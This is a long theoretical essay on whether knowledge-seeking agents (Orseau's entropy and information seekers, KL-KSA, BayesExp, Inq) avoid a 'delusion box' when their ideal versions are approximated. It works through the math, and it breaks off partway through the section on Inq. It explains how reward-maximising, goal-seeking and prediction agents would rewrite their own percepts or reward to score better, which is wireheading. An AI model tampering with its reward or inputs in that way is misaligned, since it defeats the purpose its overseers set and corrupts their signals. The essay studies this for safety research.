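# Whether Knowledge-Seeking Agents Still Resist Self-Delusion When They Are Approximated

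## What are a knowledge-seeking agent and a delusion box?

A knowledge-seeking agent is a theoretical model of an artificial agent whose only goal is to learn about the world it acts in. The model comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) describes an agent that receives no such reward. The agent instead scores its own experience by how much it learns, and chooses its actions accordingly.

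Such agents are of interest partly because of a safety problem. A capable agent that works for reward may discover that tampering with the reward signal yields more reward than doing the task. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats could stimulate the reward circuits of their own brains. Muehlhauser (2013), in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, asked Orseau why a knowledge-seeking agent would behave differently. Orseau answered that an agent cannot put new knowledge in the world for itself to find, because it already knows what it would be putting there.

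This idea depends heavily on what "knows" and "new" mean. The theory behind it assumes the agent has unlimited computing power, exact probabilistic reasoning and a list of hypotheses that includes the truth. Nobody can build an agent with all of these in a world of any complexity, so it matters which parts of the argument need them.

### Actions, percepts and beliefs

At each step t, the agent takes an action aₜ, and then the environment returns a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and, if the agent is the ordinary kind, a reward. The history is the full record of actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that picks the next action given the history. The theory treats an environment as a rule that assigns probabilities to the next percept given the history and the latest action.

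This description of a world deliberately assumes little. It does not require that the agent sees everything relevant, that situations recur, or that mistakes can be undone. However, it places the agent outside the environment, exchanging messages with it, whereas a real machine is a physical part of the world, and the rest of the world can alter its internal workings.

The agent does not know which environment it faces. It has a model class M, a set of candidate environments, and it gives each candidate ν (each hypothesis) a weight w(ν) that expresses its degree of belief. Its overall prediction is the mixture ξ, the average of the hypotheses' predictions with the weights as shares:

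ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) × ν(e)

Here ν(e) is the probability that hypothesis ν gives to percept e after the history so far, and the sum runs over the whole model class. When a percept arrives, the agent revises each weight by Bayes' rule:

new w(ν) = w(ν) × ν(e) / ξ(e)

A hypothesis therefore gains weight exactly when it gave the percept a higher probability than the mixture did.

Suppose the agent finds a coin and considers only two hypotheses: it lands heads nine times in ten, or one time in ten. With a weight of ½ on each, the mixture gives heads a probability of ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.5. If the agent flips the coin and sees heads, the weight of the first hypothesis rises to ½ × 0.9 / 0.5 = 0.9, and the weight of the second drops to 0.1. The mixture now gives heads a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 on the next flip.

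Because the update only multiplies, a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero. If the coin is fair, the agent can never find this out. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of one wrong answer by nine and each tail divides them by nine, so the beliefs move back and forth for as long as the flipping continues. The theory rules out such cases by assuming that the true environment, usually written μ, belongs to M, which makes the agent well-specified. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, a thesis that implemented several of these agents, calls this assumption the only strong one in the setup.

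AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is the best-known reward-maximising agent. Its model class is about as large as it can be, containing every computable environment, meaning every one that some computer program could generate. Each environment ν starts with the weight 2^−K(ν), where K(ν), its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Every extra bit halves the weight, so simpler environments start with more weight. To plan, AIXI considers every action it could take, every percept that could follow, every action after that and so on, averaging over the percepts according to ξ and choosing the best action at each turn. It takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected reward, then plans again after the next percept. No computer can do this, because even K is incomputable. Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024) treat AIXI as a theoretical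 gold standard and as a target for practical algorithms to approximate.

### Three ways to score knowledge

A knowledge seeker keeps AIXI's beliefs and AIXI's way of planning. As Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, point out, an implementer has to change only the utility function, the number that the agent attaches to each step and tries to add up over the future. The literature has three main candidates:

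- Square: u = −ξ(e)
- Shannon: u = −log ξ(e)
- KL (for Kullback–Leibler): u = Ent(w before e) − Ent(w after e)

In the KL formula, Ent(w) = −Σ w(ν) log w(ν) is the entropy of the agent's beliefs. It is zero when the agent puts all its weight on one hypothesis and largest when the agent spreads its weight evenly. The unit is the bit when the logarithm is base 2.

The Square and Shannon agents score a percept by how improbable it was under the mixture. They differ mainly in how they score very rare percepts. The Square utility can never exceed zero, while the Shannon utility grows without limit as the probability falls, so one very rare percept can outweigh many ordinary ones. The KL agent scores a percept by how much it narrows down the remaining hypotheses, and the percept's improbability matters only insofar as it contributes to that narrowing. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability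 of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, call the Shannon agent entropy-seeking and the KL agent information-seeking. The term "entropy-seeking" fits the Square agent equally well.

The names come from what each utility looks like on average, when the agent predicts its percepts with ξ. Square gives −Σ ξ(e)², and Shannon gives −Σ ξ(e) log ξ(e), the entropy of the mixture's prediction. For the KL agent, Aslanides works the average out in a few lines. One writes out the difference between the two entropies, weights it by ξ(e), and uses Bayes' rule to replace the ratio of new weight to old weight by ν(e)/ξ(e). What remains is

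expected gain = Σ w(ν) × KL(ν‖ξ), where KL(ν‖ξ) = Σ ν(e) log [ν(e)/ξ(e)].

KL(ν‖ξ) measures how far a single hypothesis's prediction is from the mixture's prediction, and it is zero only when the two are identical. So the KL agent expects no gain from an action exactly when all the hypotheses that still have weight assign the same probabilities to its outcomes.

Expected gain is the agent's forecast of how much its uncertainty will fall. The realised gain, which is how much it actually falls, may be quite different and can even be negative. In the coin example, the first head cut the entropy of the agent's beliefs from 1 bit to 0.469 bits. If the second flip comes up tails, the weights return to ½ each and the entropy rises back to 1 bit, a realised gain of −0.531 bits. The expected gain, which averages over the possible outcomes under the agent's own mixture, is never negative.

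### Ignorance and chance

An agent predicting the coin's flips faces two kinds of uncertainty. It does not know the coin's bias, but it could learn it from more flips. Statisticians call this epistemic uncertainty. Even if the agent knew the bias exactly, it could not predict the next flip with certainty, and more data would not help. This is aleatoric uncertainty. Aslanides and colleagues make the same distinction for each term w(ν) × ν(e) in the mixture. A weight w(ν) strictly between 0 and 1 reflects uncertainty in the agent's beliefs, and a ν(e) strictly between 0 and 1 reflects noise in the environment.

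The mixture's prediction for the first flip of the found coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and the Shannon agent counts all of it. The KL agent's expected gain is only the epistemic part, 0.531 bits. The other 0.469 bits are the entropy of a coin whose nine-to-one bias is already known.

The agent also has a second coin, which it already knows is fair. The expected utility of a single flip is then as follows.

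| Agent | Found coin, first flip | Found coin, bias learned | Coin known to be fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | −0.5 | −0.82 | −0.5 |
| Shannon | 1 bit | 0.469 bits | 1 bit |
| KL | 0.531 bits | 0 | 0 |

At the start, the Square and Shannon agents are indifferent between the found coin and the fair coin, even though they could learn something only from the found one. Once they have learned its bias, they prefer the fair coin forever. The KL agent flips the found coin for as long as it expects to learn from it, and never has a reason to flip the fair one. A richer source of noise widens the gap. A screen that shows one of 1,024 patterns at random gives the Shannon agent 10 bits at every step, more than it could get from most parts of an ordinary world, and keeps the Square agent's score at −1/1,024, just below the best it can get.

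The entropy seekers make sense in the setting for which Orseau designed them, where the environment is deterministic. Each hypothesis then gives a percept probability 1 or 0, so the mixture's ξ(e) is the combined weight of the hypotheses that predicted e, and an improbable percept refutes hypotheses that held a large share of the weight. All the uncertainty is epistemic, so seeking surprise is much the same as seeking knowledge. This is no longer true once the model class includes chance. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) introduced the KL agent for this wider setting.

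### The delusion box

The argument's test case is the delusion box, which Ring and Orseau (2011) introduced in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They thought that, in practice, an intelligent agent with a lot of control over its immediate surroundings would likely find a way to control its own inputs sooner or later. To model this, they split the world into an inner environment, which does everything a world normally does, and a delusion box, which sits between that environment and the agent's senses.

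Each action accordingly has two parts, aₜ = ⟨dₜ, aᵉₜ⟩. The part aᵉₜ goes to the inner environment as an ordinary action, such as a step to the left. The part dₜ is a short computer program, which goes to the box. The inner environment responds to aᵉₜ with an observation oᵉₜ. The box runs the program on that observation, and the agent receives only the result:

oₜ = dₜ(oᵉₜ)

The program starts as the identity function, which passes everything through unchanged, so an agent that leaves it alone sees the world as it is. The agent can also choose any other program. The program can blank out the observation, replace it with a fixed picture or play back a sequence the agent has composed. It can also edit one component and leave the rest alone. For example, a reward-maximising agent could set the reward to its maximum at every step and still watch the inner environment through the same channel.

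Ring and Orseau also assume that the inner environment cannot read the program, so it cannot punish the agent for using the box or react to its use in any other way. The agent does not know at the start that its actions have two parts. Their analysis begins once the agent has explored enough to be as confident that the box exists as the argument requires.

Trying the box is not yet self-delusion. What the box does is a fact about the world like any other, and a curious agent has reason to test it. Self-delusion in the sense that matters here is a steady choice of fabricated observations over real ones, because the fabricated ones score better by the agent's own measure. (The phrase has another use in the same literature: the "self-delusion problem" of Veness, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Partition Tree Weighting for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits*, is the failure of a predictor to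 keep its own actions apart from its observations.)

The knowledge seeker in Ring and Orseau's paper, which predates the KL agent, belongs with the Square agent. Its utility is −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the combined prior weight of all the programs that would have reproduced the history h, and it counts this utility at a single step, a fixed distance into the future. Because its hypotheses are deterministic programs, it does best by reaching a history that refutes as many of them as possible. The original claim that a knowledge seeker will leave the box alone is therefore about an entropy seeker in a deterministic setting.

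### Two ways to fail

An agent can treat fabricated or random input as informative. Such percepts raise the agent's utility but carry no information about the world that it could use. For example, a Shannon agent may watch a random screen even when it is certain that the screen shows noise, because its utility function rewards improbable percepts whatever their source. This requires neither a delusion box nor a false belief. Orseau conceded to Muehlhauser that his 2011 agent might watch a detuned television forever, and that one could well call this self-delusion.

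An agent can also act on errors in its own model, even when its input is accurate. It plans using the gain it expects under its own hypotheses, so if these are wrong, it will choose actions that look informative and learn little from them. Switching from Shannon to KL does not remove this problem. Suppose the earlier agent, which allows only for a nine-to-one bias in either direction, has the KL utility and the coin is fair. Whenever the numbers of heads and tails are equal, its weights return to ½ each and it expects to gain another 0.531 bits from the next flip. With a fair coin this happens infinitely often, so the expected gains add up without limit, but the agent's total actual gain can never exceed the 1 bit of uncertainty it started with.

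## What has been proved about the ideal agent, and what has only been argued?

Ring and Orseau argued that a knowledge seeker will leave the delusion box alone, but they did not fully prove it. The theorems that Orseau and his co-authors published around the same time and later are about how well knowledge seekers learn and bear on the box only indirectly. For the information seeker, the conclusion can be proved in a few lines from the definition of expected gain, if several strong premises hold.

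### Why the other agents use the box

Ring and Orseau compared four agents that form beliefs and plan in the same way but differ in their utility functions and in how they weight near and distant steps. Their paper makes one numbered statement about each agent.

Statement 1 is that an agent that maximises reward will use the box. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1, that the agent gives probability P to the existence of the box, and that it expects an average reward of r per step if it leaves the box alone. Programming the box to show a reward of 1 is then worth at least P per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1, where the last term generously assumes that the agent would earn the full reward in any world without a box. The box wins once

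P > 1 / (2 − r).

If honest work earns 0.5 per step, the agent switches to the box when it is about 67% sure that the box exists. If honest work earns 0.9, it switches at about 91%. The threshold is below 1 whenever honest work earns less than the maximum.

According to Statement 2, a goal-seeking agent will use the box too. This agent receives a utility of 1 once, when its observations meet a fixed goal, and each step of delay halves the value. Suppose the box needs n steps to produce observations that meet the goal, and reaching the goal without the box takes l steps. If the box works with probability P, using it is worth at least P × 2^−n, while the honest route is worth 2^−l. The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 2^(n−l). If n is 3 and l is 10, any probability above 1 in 128 is enough. The argument requires l to be larger than n, because the agent has no reason to use the box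 if it can reach the goal just as fast without it.

Statement 3 covers an agent that scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It makes roughly −log ρ(q) errors before it settles on an environment q, where ρ(q) is the prior weight of q, because each error discards at least half of the remaining weight. Together, the worlds that contain a box have more prior weight than the true world alone. If they hold one eighth of the prior weight and the true world holds 2^−100, the agent needs about three errors to learn that there is a box and about a hundred to learn the rest. Once worlds with a box hold most of the remaining weight, the agent has the box print something predictable and stops making errors.

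Unlike the reward maximiser, the goal seeker and the predictor have to replace the observations themselves, so they go blind.

### The argument for the knowledge seeker

Statement 4 is that the optimal knowledge seeker "will not consistently use the delusion box". This agent acts to minimise ρ(h), the combined prior weight of the programs that would have reproduced its history. With the same numbers as before, if the agent chooses a sequence for the box to play, every world with a box reproduces that sequence, so the agent can refute none of them and ρ(h) stays at one eighth or above. Real observations do refute worlds with a box and can bring ρ(h) down towards 2^−100, so the agent does better by looking at the world.

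Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems and proofs, although they give proofs where they can. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, remarked that the arguments for Statements 1 to 3 look formal but are not complete proofs. Statement 4 is further limited because, unlike the first three, it is about an agent that already knows the true environment instead of one that learns. This agent predicts its observations perfectly, but its utility still depends on how many hypotheses the history would refute for someone who started out ignorant. Ring and Orseau say they expect the learning version to behave similarly, yet in the discussion that follows they list it as the only one of the four learners that will avoid constant use of the box.

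The word "consistently" also allows some use of the box. The argument assumes that using the box loses information, which is true of a program that replaces the picture of the world but not of every program. For example, a program that inverted the colours of each picture would be harmless even if the agent ran it forever, because the agent could invert them back and lose no information.

The agent's horizon creates a less harmless case. The agent cares about ρ(h) only m steps ahead, and that point moves forward with every step. Suppose two looks are enough to learn everything about the world and m is ten. The agent loses nothing by spending the current step on the box, because it can take both looks later. The same is true at the next step. Ring and Orseau's agents break ties by a fixed ordering of the actions, so if the box comes first, the agent may put off looking forever. The problem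 disappears in a world so rich that every extra look refutes something more, which fits their picture of the inner environment as the more complex part of the world.

But even in a world of this kind, a knowledge-seeking agent may prefer a delusion box that can generate randomness. Hibbard (2015) states two conditions for Statement 4 in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. The programs in the box must be unable to produce all observations at random with equal probability, and the agent must be unable to predict the environment. When both hold, Hibbard concludes only that a knowledge-seeking agent *may* prefer real observations.

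The first condition matters because the agent scores best, on average, when all observations are equally likely. A screen with eight pixels, each on or off, can show 256 patterns. A box with a random number generator could make them equally likely at every step, and no real scene viewed through the same screen could be less predictable. Ring and Orseau's own box meets the condition because it applies a fixed function to each observation, and a fixed function cannot output more entropy than it receives. The second condition matters because real observations that the agent can already predict refute nothing either.

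Hibbard also had a more practical reservation, which was that knowledge seekers have a very specialised utility function. He wanted a remedy for self-delusion that would work for agents with other purposes, so he proposed computing utility from the agent's learned model of the environment instead of from its observations.

### What the theorems establish

Statement 4 leaves open whether an agent that has to learn its environment eventually does as well as one that already knows it. Orseau proved in 2011 that his original knowledge seeker does, for a certain class of horizon functions, and the journal version (Orseau, 2014) contains the same result. He proved that the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, which means that in every environment in the model class, the gap between the value it achieves and the best achievable value shrinks to zero with probability 1. (Weak asymptotic optimality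 requires only that the average of the gap over time shrinks to zero.) According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, the entropy seeker and the information seeker are both strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments.

AIXI explores too little to overcome the bias in its prior weights. If it starts out nearly certain that opening a door leads to a heavy loss of reward, it may never open the door and never find out that it was wrong. A knowledge-seeking agent has no reward to lose, and Orseau told Muehlhauser that for such an agent, exploration is exploitation.

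The theorem and Statement 4 together support the conclusion about the box, but less strongly than they seem to. The learning agent's value approaches the informed agent's, and if the argument above is right, the informed agent does not settle on fabricated observations. But the theorem compares values, not actions, so it allows the agent to keep using the box when doing so barely lowers its value. It also sets no time by which the gap between the two values must be small. And an agent that has fallen into a trap counts as optimal from then on, because no other policy could do better from inside the trap.

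The most important requirement is that the world is deterministic. Deterministic hypotheses can represent a screen of random patterns only as a huge set in which each hypothesis specifies one particular sequence. Every new pattern refutes most of the remaining hypotheses, so the agent treats every pattern as knowledge. Orseau's first agent would therefore watch a detuned television forever.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that the entropy seeker may fail to seek knowledge even without noise if its hypotheses are semimeasures, whose probabilities may add up to less than 1 because the program behind them may stop producing output. The missing probability can make a percept look improbable, and so valuable to a Shannon agent, even when all the hypotheses agree about it.

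Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter dropped the restriction to deterministic worlds in 2013. Their information seeker, KL-KSA, works with any countable class of stochastic environments and any prior weights. They were most interested in the class of all stochastic computable environments, with weights based on Solomonoff's universal prior, which favours short programs. They showed that KL-KSA learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, does not treat noise as information, and avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. The agent also behaved as they expected in a few toy experiments.

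The most demanding of these results concerns actions the agent does not take. A Bayesian predictor normally becomes accurate only about what it keeps observing. If it always turns left, its beliefs about the right-hand corridor may stay wrong forever. It is easiest to see why an information seeker does better when the model class is finite and the agent discounts each further step by a constant factor.

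The agent's total expected gain over its lifetime is at most the entropy of its initial beliefs. Because the expected gains are non-negative and their sum is finite, the part of the sum that remains after step t must tend to zero, so even the agent's best plan eventually has almost no expected gain. The same is then true of every other plan, including those the agent will never carry out. By the formula for expected gain, this can happen only if the hypotheses that still have substantial weight make nearly the same predictions under each plan. The true environment is among them, because it started with a positive weight and, with probability 1, Bayesian updating does not drive that weight towards zero. The agent's predictions must therefore approach the truth for the right-hand corridor as well as the left.

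The result about traps rules out a different form of self-delusion. Orseau told Muehlhauser that an agent whose goal was to predict all its possible futures might jump into a trap where every observation is the same whatever it does, because its predictions there would be perfect. An information seeker gains nothing in such a trap. Every hypothesis predicts the same observations, so seeing them doesn't reduce its uncertainty about the rest of the world.

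This reasoning applies only to traps that the agent can foresee. Suppose the agent has learned everything except whether a certain door leads to a trap, and it considers both answers equally likely. Opening the door would give it 1 bit of information and any other action would give it none, so it opens the door.

### Why a box with a known program is worth nothing

The theorems establish that KL-KSA learns well and ignores noise. To get from there to the delusion box, one can start from the formula for expected gain, Σ w(ν) × KL(ν‖ξ), which Aslanides and colleagues attribute to Lattimore. Written out in full, it is

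expected gain = Σ Σ w(ν) × ν(e) × log [ν(e) / ξ(e)],

where the sums run over all hypotheses ν and all percepts e. Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by w(ν) shows what this quantity is. The top becomes w(ν) × ν(e), the probability that ν is true and e occurs. The bottom becomes w(ν) × ξ(e), which is what this probability would be if the percept had nothing to do with which hypothesis is true. Information theorists call the whole sum the mutual information between hypothesis and percept. It is zero exactly when the two are independent.

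Splitting the logarithm gives another useful form:

expected gain = Ent(ξ) − Σ w(ν) × Ent(ν).

Here Ent(ξ) is the Shannon agent's expected utility. The other term is the contribution of noise, which is the average entropy that would remain if the agent knew which hypothesis was true. This term is zero when every hypothesis in the class is deterministic, so the Shannon and KL agents then expect the same utility from every action.

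Suppose the agent programs the box to ignore its input and print zeros. The agent knows the program and how the box works, so every hypothesis with any weight gives the zeros a probability of 1, and so does the mixture. Every fraction in the formula is then 1, every logarithm is 0, and the expected gain is 0.

The same happens if the program flips fair coins. No hypothesis predicts which pattern will come up, but they all give each pattern the same probability, so the fractions are again 1. An information seeker therefore does not need Hibbard's condition that the box be unable to produce uniform randomness. Bayes' rule also leaves the agent's weights unchanged whichever pattern appears, so the realised gain is zero every time, not just on average.

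Some programs pass on part of the real observation, for example by blurring or cropping it. A standard result, the data-processing inequality, shows that processing an observation can never increase the information it carries about something else. So at any single step, an edited observation is worth no more than the original.

Even over many steps, the box cannot help the agent reach more informative situations, because Ring and Orseau assume that the inner environment cannot read the program. With the box switched off, the agent could look at the real observation, work out what the program would have shown, and take the same action in the inner environment as it would have taken with the box on. It would have at least as much information at every step. So an information seeker that knows how the box works never does better by using it. This goes beyond Statement 4, since it applies to an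 agent that is still learning about the inner environment.

The assumption about the inner environment is essential, because if a door there opened only for agents that had blanked out their screens, an information seeker would blank out its screen to get through.

The agent also has a reason to try the box before it knows how the box works. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the box exists, and it sends the box a program that prints eight zeros. If there is no box, the agent expects eight random bits. It expects to gain 0.46 bits of information from the test. If the zeros appear, the probability that there is no box drops to about 1 in 2,300, and the agent expects to gain less than 0.006 bits from repeating the test.

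### Four worlds and three options

A small example shows how the entropy seeker and the information seeker differ. An agent considers four worlds, A, B, C and D, equally likely, so it has 2 bits of uncertainty. It can look at a lamp that is on in A and B and off in C and D, have the box print eight zeros, or have the box print the results of eight fair coin flips. The expected utilities are as follows.

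| Option | Square | Shannon | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look at the lamp | −0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Box prints eight zeros | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Box prints eight coin flips | −0.004 | 8 bits | 0 |

The mixture assigns probability ½ to the lamp being on, so the Shannon agent scores 1 bit whatever it sees. The KL agent also scores 1 bit, because looking rules out two of the four worlds. All three agents rank the lamp above the zeros. If the box could print only fixed sequences, they would all look at the lamp, and the two kinds of knowledge seeker would seem equally resistant to self-delusion.

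The agents score the coin flips differently. Each of the 256 possible patterns has a probability of 1/256, so the Shannon agent scores 8 bits at every step. It could not score this much by looking at lamps, even if it identified the true world at once, because there are only 2 bits to learn. The Square agent also prefers the flips. The KL agent scores nothing from them, because A, B, C and D stay exactly as likely as they were at the start, however many flips it sees.

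Suppose the KL agent looks at the lamp and finds it on, which leaves A and B. A second lamp, on in A and off in B, is worth another bit. After that the agent knows which world it is in, and looking at either lamp is worth 0, as are the zeros and the coin flips. It is now indifferent between the real world and the box, so its choice depends on how it breaks ties, and it may well watch zeros from then on. This is not self-delusion by the definition used here, because the fabricated observations do not score better than the real ones, but the agent's utility function gives it no reason to keep observing the real world.

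In a large model class, the agent may never become completely certain, so it may always keep some preference for the real world. But its remaining uncertainty limits the total information it can expect to gain, and the advantage of real observations over fabricated ones shrinks as that uncertainty does.

### The premises

The case for the information seeker uses five premises:

- The model class is well-specified, including the way the box works. If the hypotheses disagreed about what the box will print and were all wrong, the agent would expect to learn from output that could never settle the matter.
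- The agent updates its beliefs exactly. Output that every hypothesis predicts equally well then leaves the weights unchanged. An approximate update could shift them, and the agent might count the shift as learning.
- The agent plans exactly. That looking at the world is at least as good as using the box helps only an agent that can find the right places to look and value them correctly.
- The agent has full foresight of its own programs. If it had the box print the millionth digit of π, an agent with unlimited computing power would know the digit in advance.
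- Nothing can tamper with the agent's beliefs. Its memory and its weights lie outside the environment, so the only way to change them is to send it a percept.

Orseau himself had doubts about the last of these. He told Muehlhauser that when he and Ring let the environment rewrite an agent's memory of its history, the agent generally seemed to have difficulty noticing. In the second half of the delusion box paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite the agent's code as well. They concluded that the knowledge seeker would still avoid the box, but that the threat of losing its code would make it more timid. Part of their argument, however, is about a related agent that scores a point whenever its input surprises it. Their model also has an infinitely fast computer outside the environment that still runs the code.

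## Can a computer approximate the ideal agent, and do the guarantees come along?

The ideal information seeker cannot run on any computer, because its beliefs and plans depend on quantities that no program can calculate exactly. A program can still estimate some of these quantities more and more closely the longer it runs. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* gives fairly encouraging results for knowledge seekers that look a finite number of steps ahead. However, the results cover only agents that are allowed to fall short of the best plan by a small margin, and a fixed margin eventually exceeds everything the agent still has to learn.

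### How incomputable is a knowledge seeker?

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every given program, whether it will ever stop. But it is easy to write a program whose answer is eventually correct. It answers "no", starts running the program in question, and switches to "yes" if that program stops. The answer changes at most once and then stays correct, although someone who reads a "no" can never tell whether it is final.

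A function f is limit computable if there is an ordinary program whose k-th answer, φ(x, k), tends to f(x) as k grows. One can interrupt the program at any time and use its latest answer, but there is no general way to find out how good that answer is.

One harder question is whether a program stops on every possible input. Even a procedure that may revise its answer any number of times will fail to settle on the right one in some cases. The arithmetical hierarchy sorts problems by this kind of difficulty, with the computable problems at the bottom. The next level, Δ₂, contains the limit-computable problems. A machine could solve these outright if it had an oracle for the halting problem, an imaginary device that instantly reports whether any ordinary program stops. Problems in Δ₃ require a stronger oracle, which reports whether machines equipped with the first oracle stop, and Δ₄ goes one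 step further. Δ₂ is the highest level that an ordinary computer can approach.

A knowledge seeker that considers every computable environment starts from a prior over programs. A computer can run all programs side by side and add 2^−length to a running total each time one of them reproduces the history. This total only rises, so it approaches the history's prior weight from below. A prediction is the ratio of two such totals, which can rise or fall as the totals grow. The ratio converges, so the prediction is limit computable, but its intermediate values don't give even a lower bound. The expected gain over a finite lifetime is calculated from these predictions and is also limit computable.

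Picking the best action is harder than estimating its value. If two actions are equally informative, the estimates of their values will converge to the same number, but which estimate is higher may keep changing forever, so the choice might never settle. It can settle if the policy only has to be ε-optimal (epsilon-optimal), meaning that after every history its value is less than ε below the best achievable value. To choose between two actions, a program can keep its current choice until the estimate for the other is higher by more than, say, ε/2. Because the estimates converge, the program switches only finitely often, and its final choice is within ε of the best.

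Leike and Hutter proved that ε-optimal policies are limit computable for both the entropy seeker and the information seeker if the agent counts what it learns only up to some finite step. Exactly optimal policies are one level higher in the arithmetical hierarchy. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* also covers agents that look infinitely far ahead and discount the future. For these agents, both kinds of policy are one level higher than in the finite case.

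| How far the agent looks ahead | ε-optimal policy | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Finite lifetime | Δ₂ (limit computable) | Δ₃ |
| Infinite future with discounting | Δ₃ | Δ₄ |

Discounting causes no such trouble for a reward maximiser. Rewards are never negative, so the total can only grow as the calculation looks further ahead, and each partial result is a lower bound. Entropy can fall as well as rise, so a knowledge seeker's partial results don't provide a bound in either direction. The table's entries are all upper bounds. It was an open question in 2015 whether knowledge seeking with a finite lifetime needs Δ₃, though Leike and Hutter expected that it does.

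### Programs that stop

Leike and Hutter give an example in which the probability lost when programs stop printing misleads an entropy seeker. The agent considers two worlds equally likely and has two actions. Action α produces a percept with probability 0.1, and the percept is 0 in the first world and 1 in the second. Action β produces the percept 0 with probability 0.5 in both worlds. If an action produces no percept, the world ends. The agent can tell the two worlds apart only by taking α.

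The mixture gives each of α's percepts a probability of 0.05, so α is worth −2 × 0.05 × log 0.05 = 0.432 bits to the agent. Action β is worth −0.5 × log 0.5 = 0.5 bits, so the agent takes β and learns nothing about which world it is in. The information seeker's formula still ranks the actions correctly, with 0.1 bits for α and 0 for β.

One remedy is to rescale the probabilities at every step so that they add up to 1. This gives α a value of 1 bit and β a value of 0, and the rescaled prior is still limit computable. A perhaps more natural remedy, removing all the programs that eventually stop printing, requires knowing which ones do. Leike and Hutter proved that, for at least some choices of the universal machine that runs the programs, the resulting prior is not limit computable.

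### Why a fixed margin is not enough

An information seeker's total expected gain is limited, so the amount left to gain eventually falls below any fixed ε. Suppose ε is 0.1 bits and the best remaining plan would gain 0.05 bits. Watching the delusion box print zeros gains nothing, but that is only 0.05 bits less than the best plan, so it counts as ε-optimal. So does every other policy, since none can fall short by more than 0.05 bits.

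An agent with a single yes-or-no question left has 0.05 bits of uncertainty when it is 99.4% sure of the answer, and 0.1 bits when it is 98.7% sure. If ε is 0.1 bits, the agent may therefore stop investigating once it is 98.7% sure. If its beliefs are well calibrated, it will be wrong about one such question in 77. That error rate may be acceptable for some purposes, but bits do not measure importance, and the open question could matter a great deal.

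The ideal agent becomes indifferent between the world and the box only when it has nothing left to learn. An ε-optimal agent may choose the box earlier, while real observations would still teach it something. The guarantee allows this choice, though it is not self-delusion in the strict sense. The agent's behaviour then depends on how the particular approximation handles near-ties. If it keeps its current action until another leads by a clear margin, and it is trying out the box when the remaining gain drops, it may never leave.

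Leike's thesis shows that ε can shrink to zero over time at any computable rate without making the policy harder to compute. A shrinking ε does not always rule out the box, however, because the remaining gain also shrinks and may shrink faster. Suppose the agent starts with 2 bits of uncertainty, each look at the world halves what is left, and ε is 1/t at step t. After three looks, 0.25 bits remain and ε is 0.33, so the box is acceptable again. A faster schedule would fix this case, but the designer has to choose it before knowing how quickly the agent will learn.

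One could also tie ε to the remaining gain, for example by always setting it to half of what is left. Then the agent could not settle on the box while there was anything to learn. But ε becomes zero when nothing is left, and the program can't determine whether the remaining gain is zero or just very small. It may therefore switch between actions forever, which the margin was introduced to prevent.

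A smaller margin also requires more computation. When a program estimates values by random sampling, its typical error falls with the square root of the number of samples. If the remaining gain drops from 0.05 to 0.0005 bits, the margin must be 100 times smaller to keep the box excluded, which takes about 10,000 times as many samples. For the universal prior, the extra time has no computable bound.

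### BayesExp

Leike and Hutter also found a use for ε-optimal information seeking in which the margin does less harm. It is based on BayesExp, an agent that Tor Lattimore defined in his 2013 thesis. BayesExp maximises reward but switches to information seeking whenever there is enough to learn, judged against a threshold εₜ that falls towards zero over time. If the best exploratory plan is expected to yield more than εₜ of information, the agent follows that plan for a whole phase. Otherwise it takes one step that maximises expected reward and checks again.

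A phase lasts until the remaining future carries at most a share εₜ of the agent's total discount weight. If each step counts 0.99 times as much as the one before and εₜ is 0.01, a phase lasts 459 steps.

BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable stochastic environments. Leike and Hutter did not expect BayesExp to be limit computable, so they replaced its exploratory plans with εₜ/2-optimal ones and its reward-seeking steps with 2^−t-optimal ones. They proved that the resulting agent is limit computable and weakly asymptotically optimal.

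The margin is harmless during exploration because a phase only begins when the agent can gain more than εₜ bits. A plan within εₜ/2 of the best must then gain at least εₜ/2 bits in expectation. An agent that knows how the delusion box works gains no information from it, so it cannot spend the whole phase there.

The proof requires the phase length divided by t × εₜ to tend to zero. This condition arises because the agent has a limited amount of information to gain. Each exploration phase gains more than εₜ bits in expectation, so by the agent's own estimate there can be at most (initial uncertainty)/εₜ phases before step t. Multiplying this number by the phase length and dividing by t bounds the share of time spent exploring. With the same discounting and a threshold of 1/√t, the bound is about 1.1% per bit of initial uncertainty after ten billion steps. For an agent that starts with 100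 bits of uncertainty, the bound therefore does not rule out exploring all the time.

### Inq

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, replaced the threshold with a probability. Their agent is called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. At each step it considers exploratory expeditions of every length m, including ones it could have begun up to m − 1 steps earlier. It takes the action that a given expedition prescribes with probability

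min { 1/(m²(m + 1)), η × expected gain of the expedition },

where η is a constant. With the remaining probability it maximises reward.

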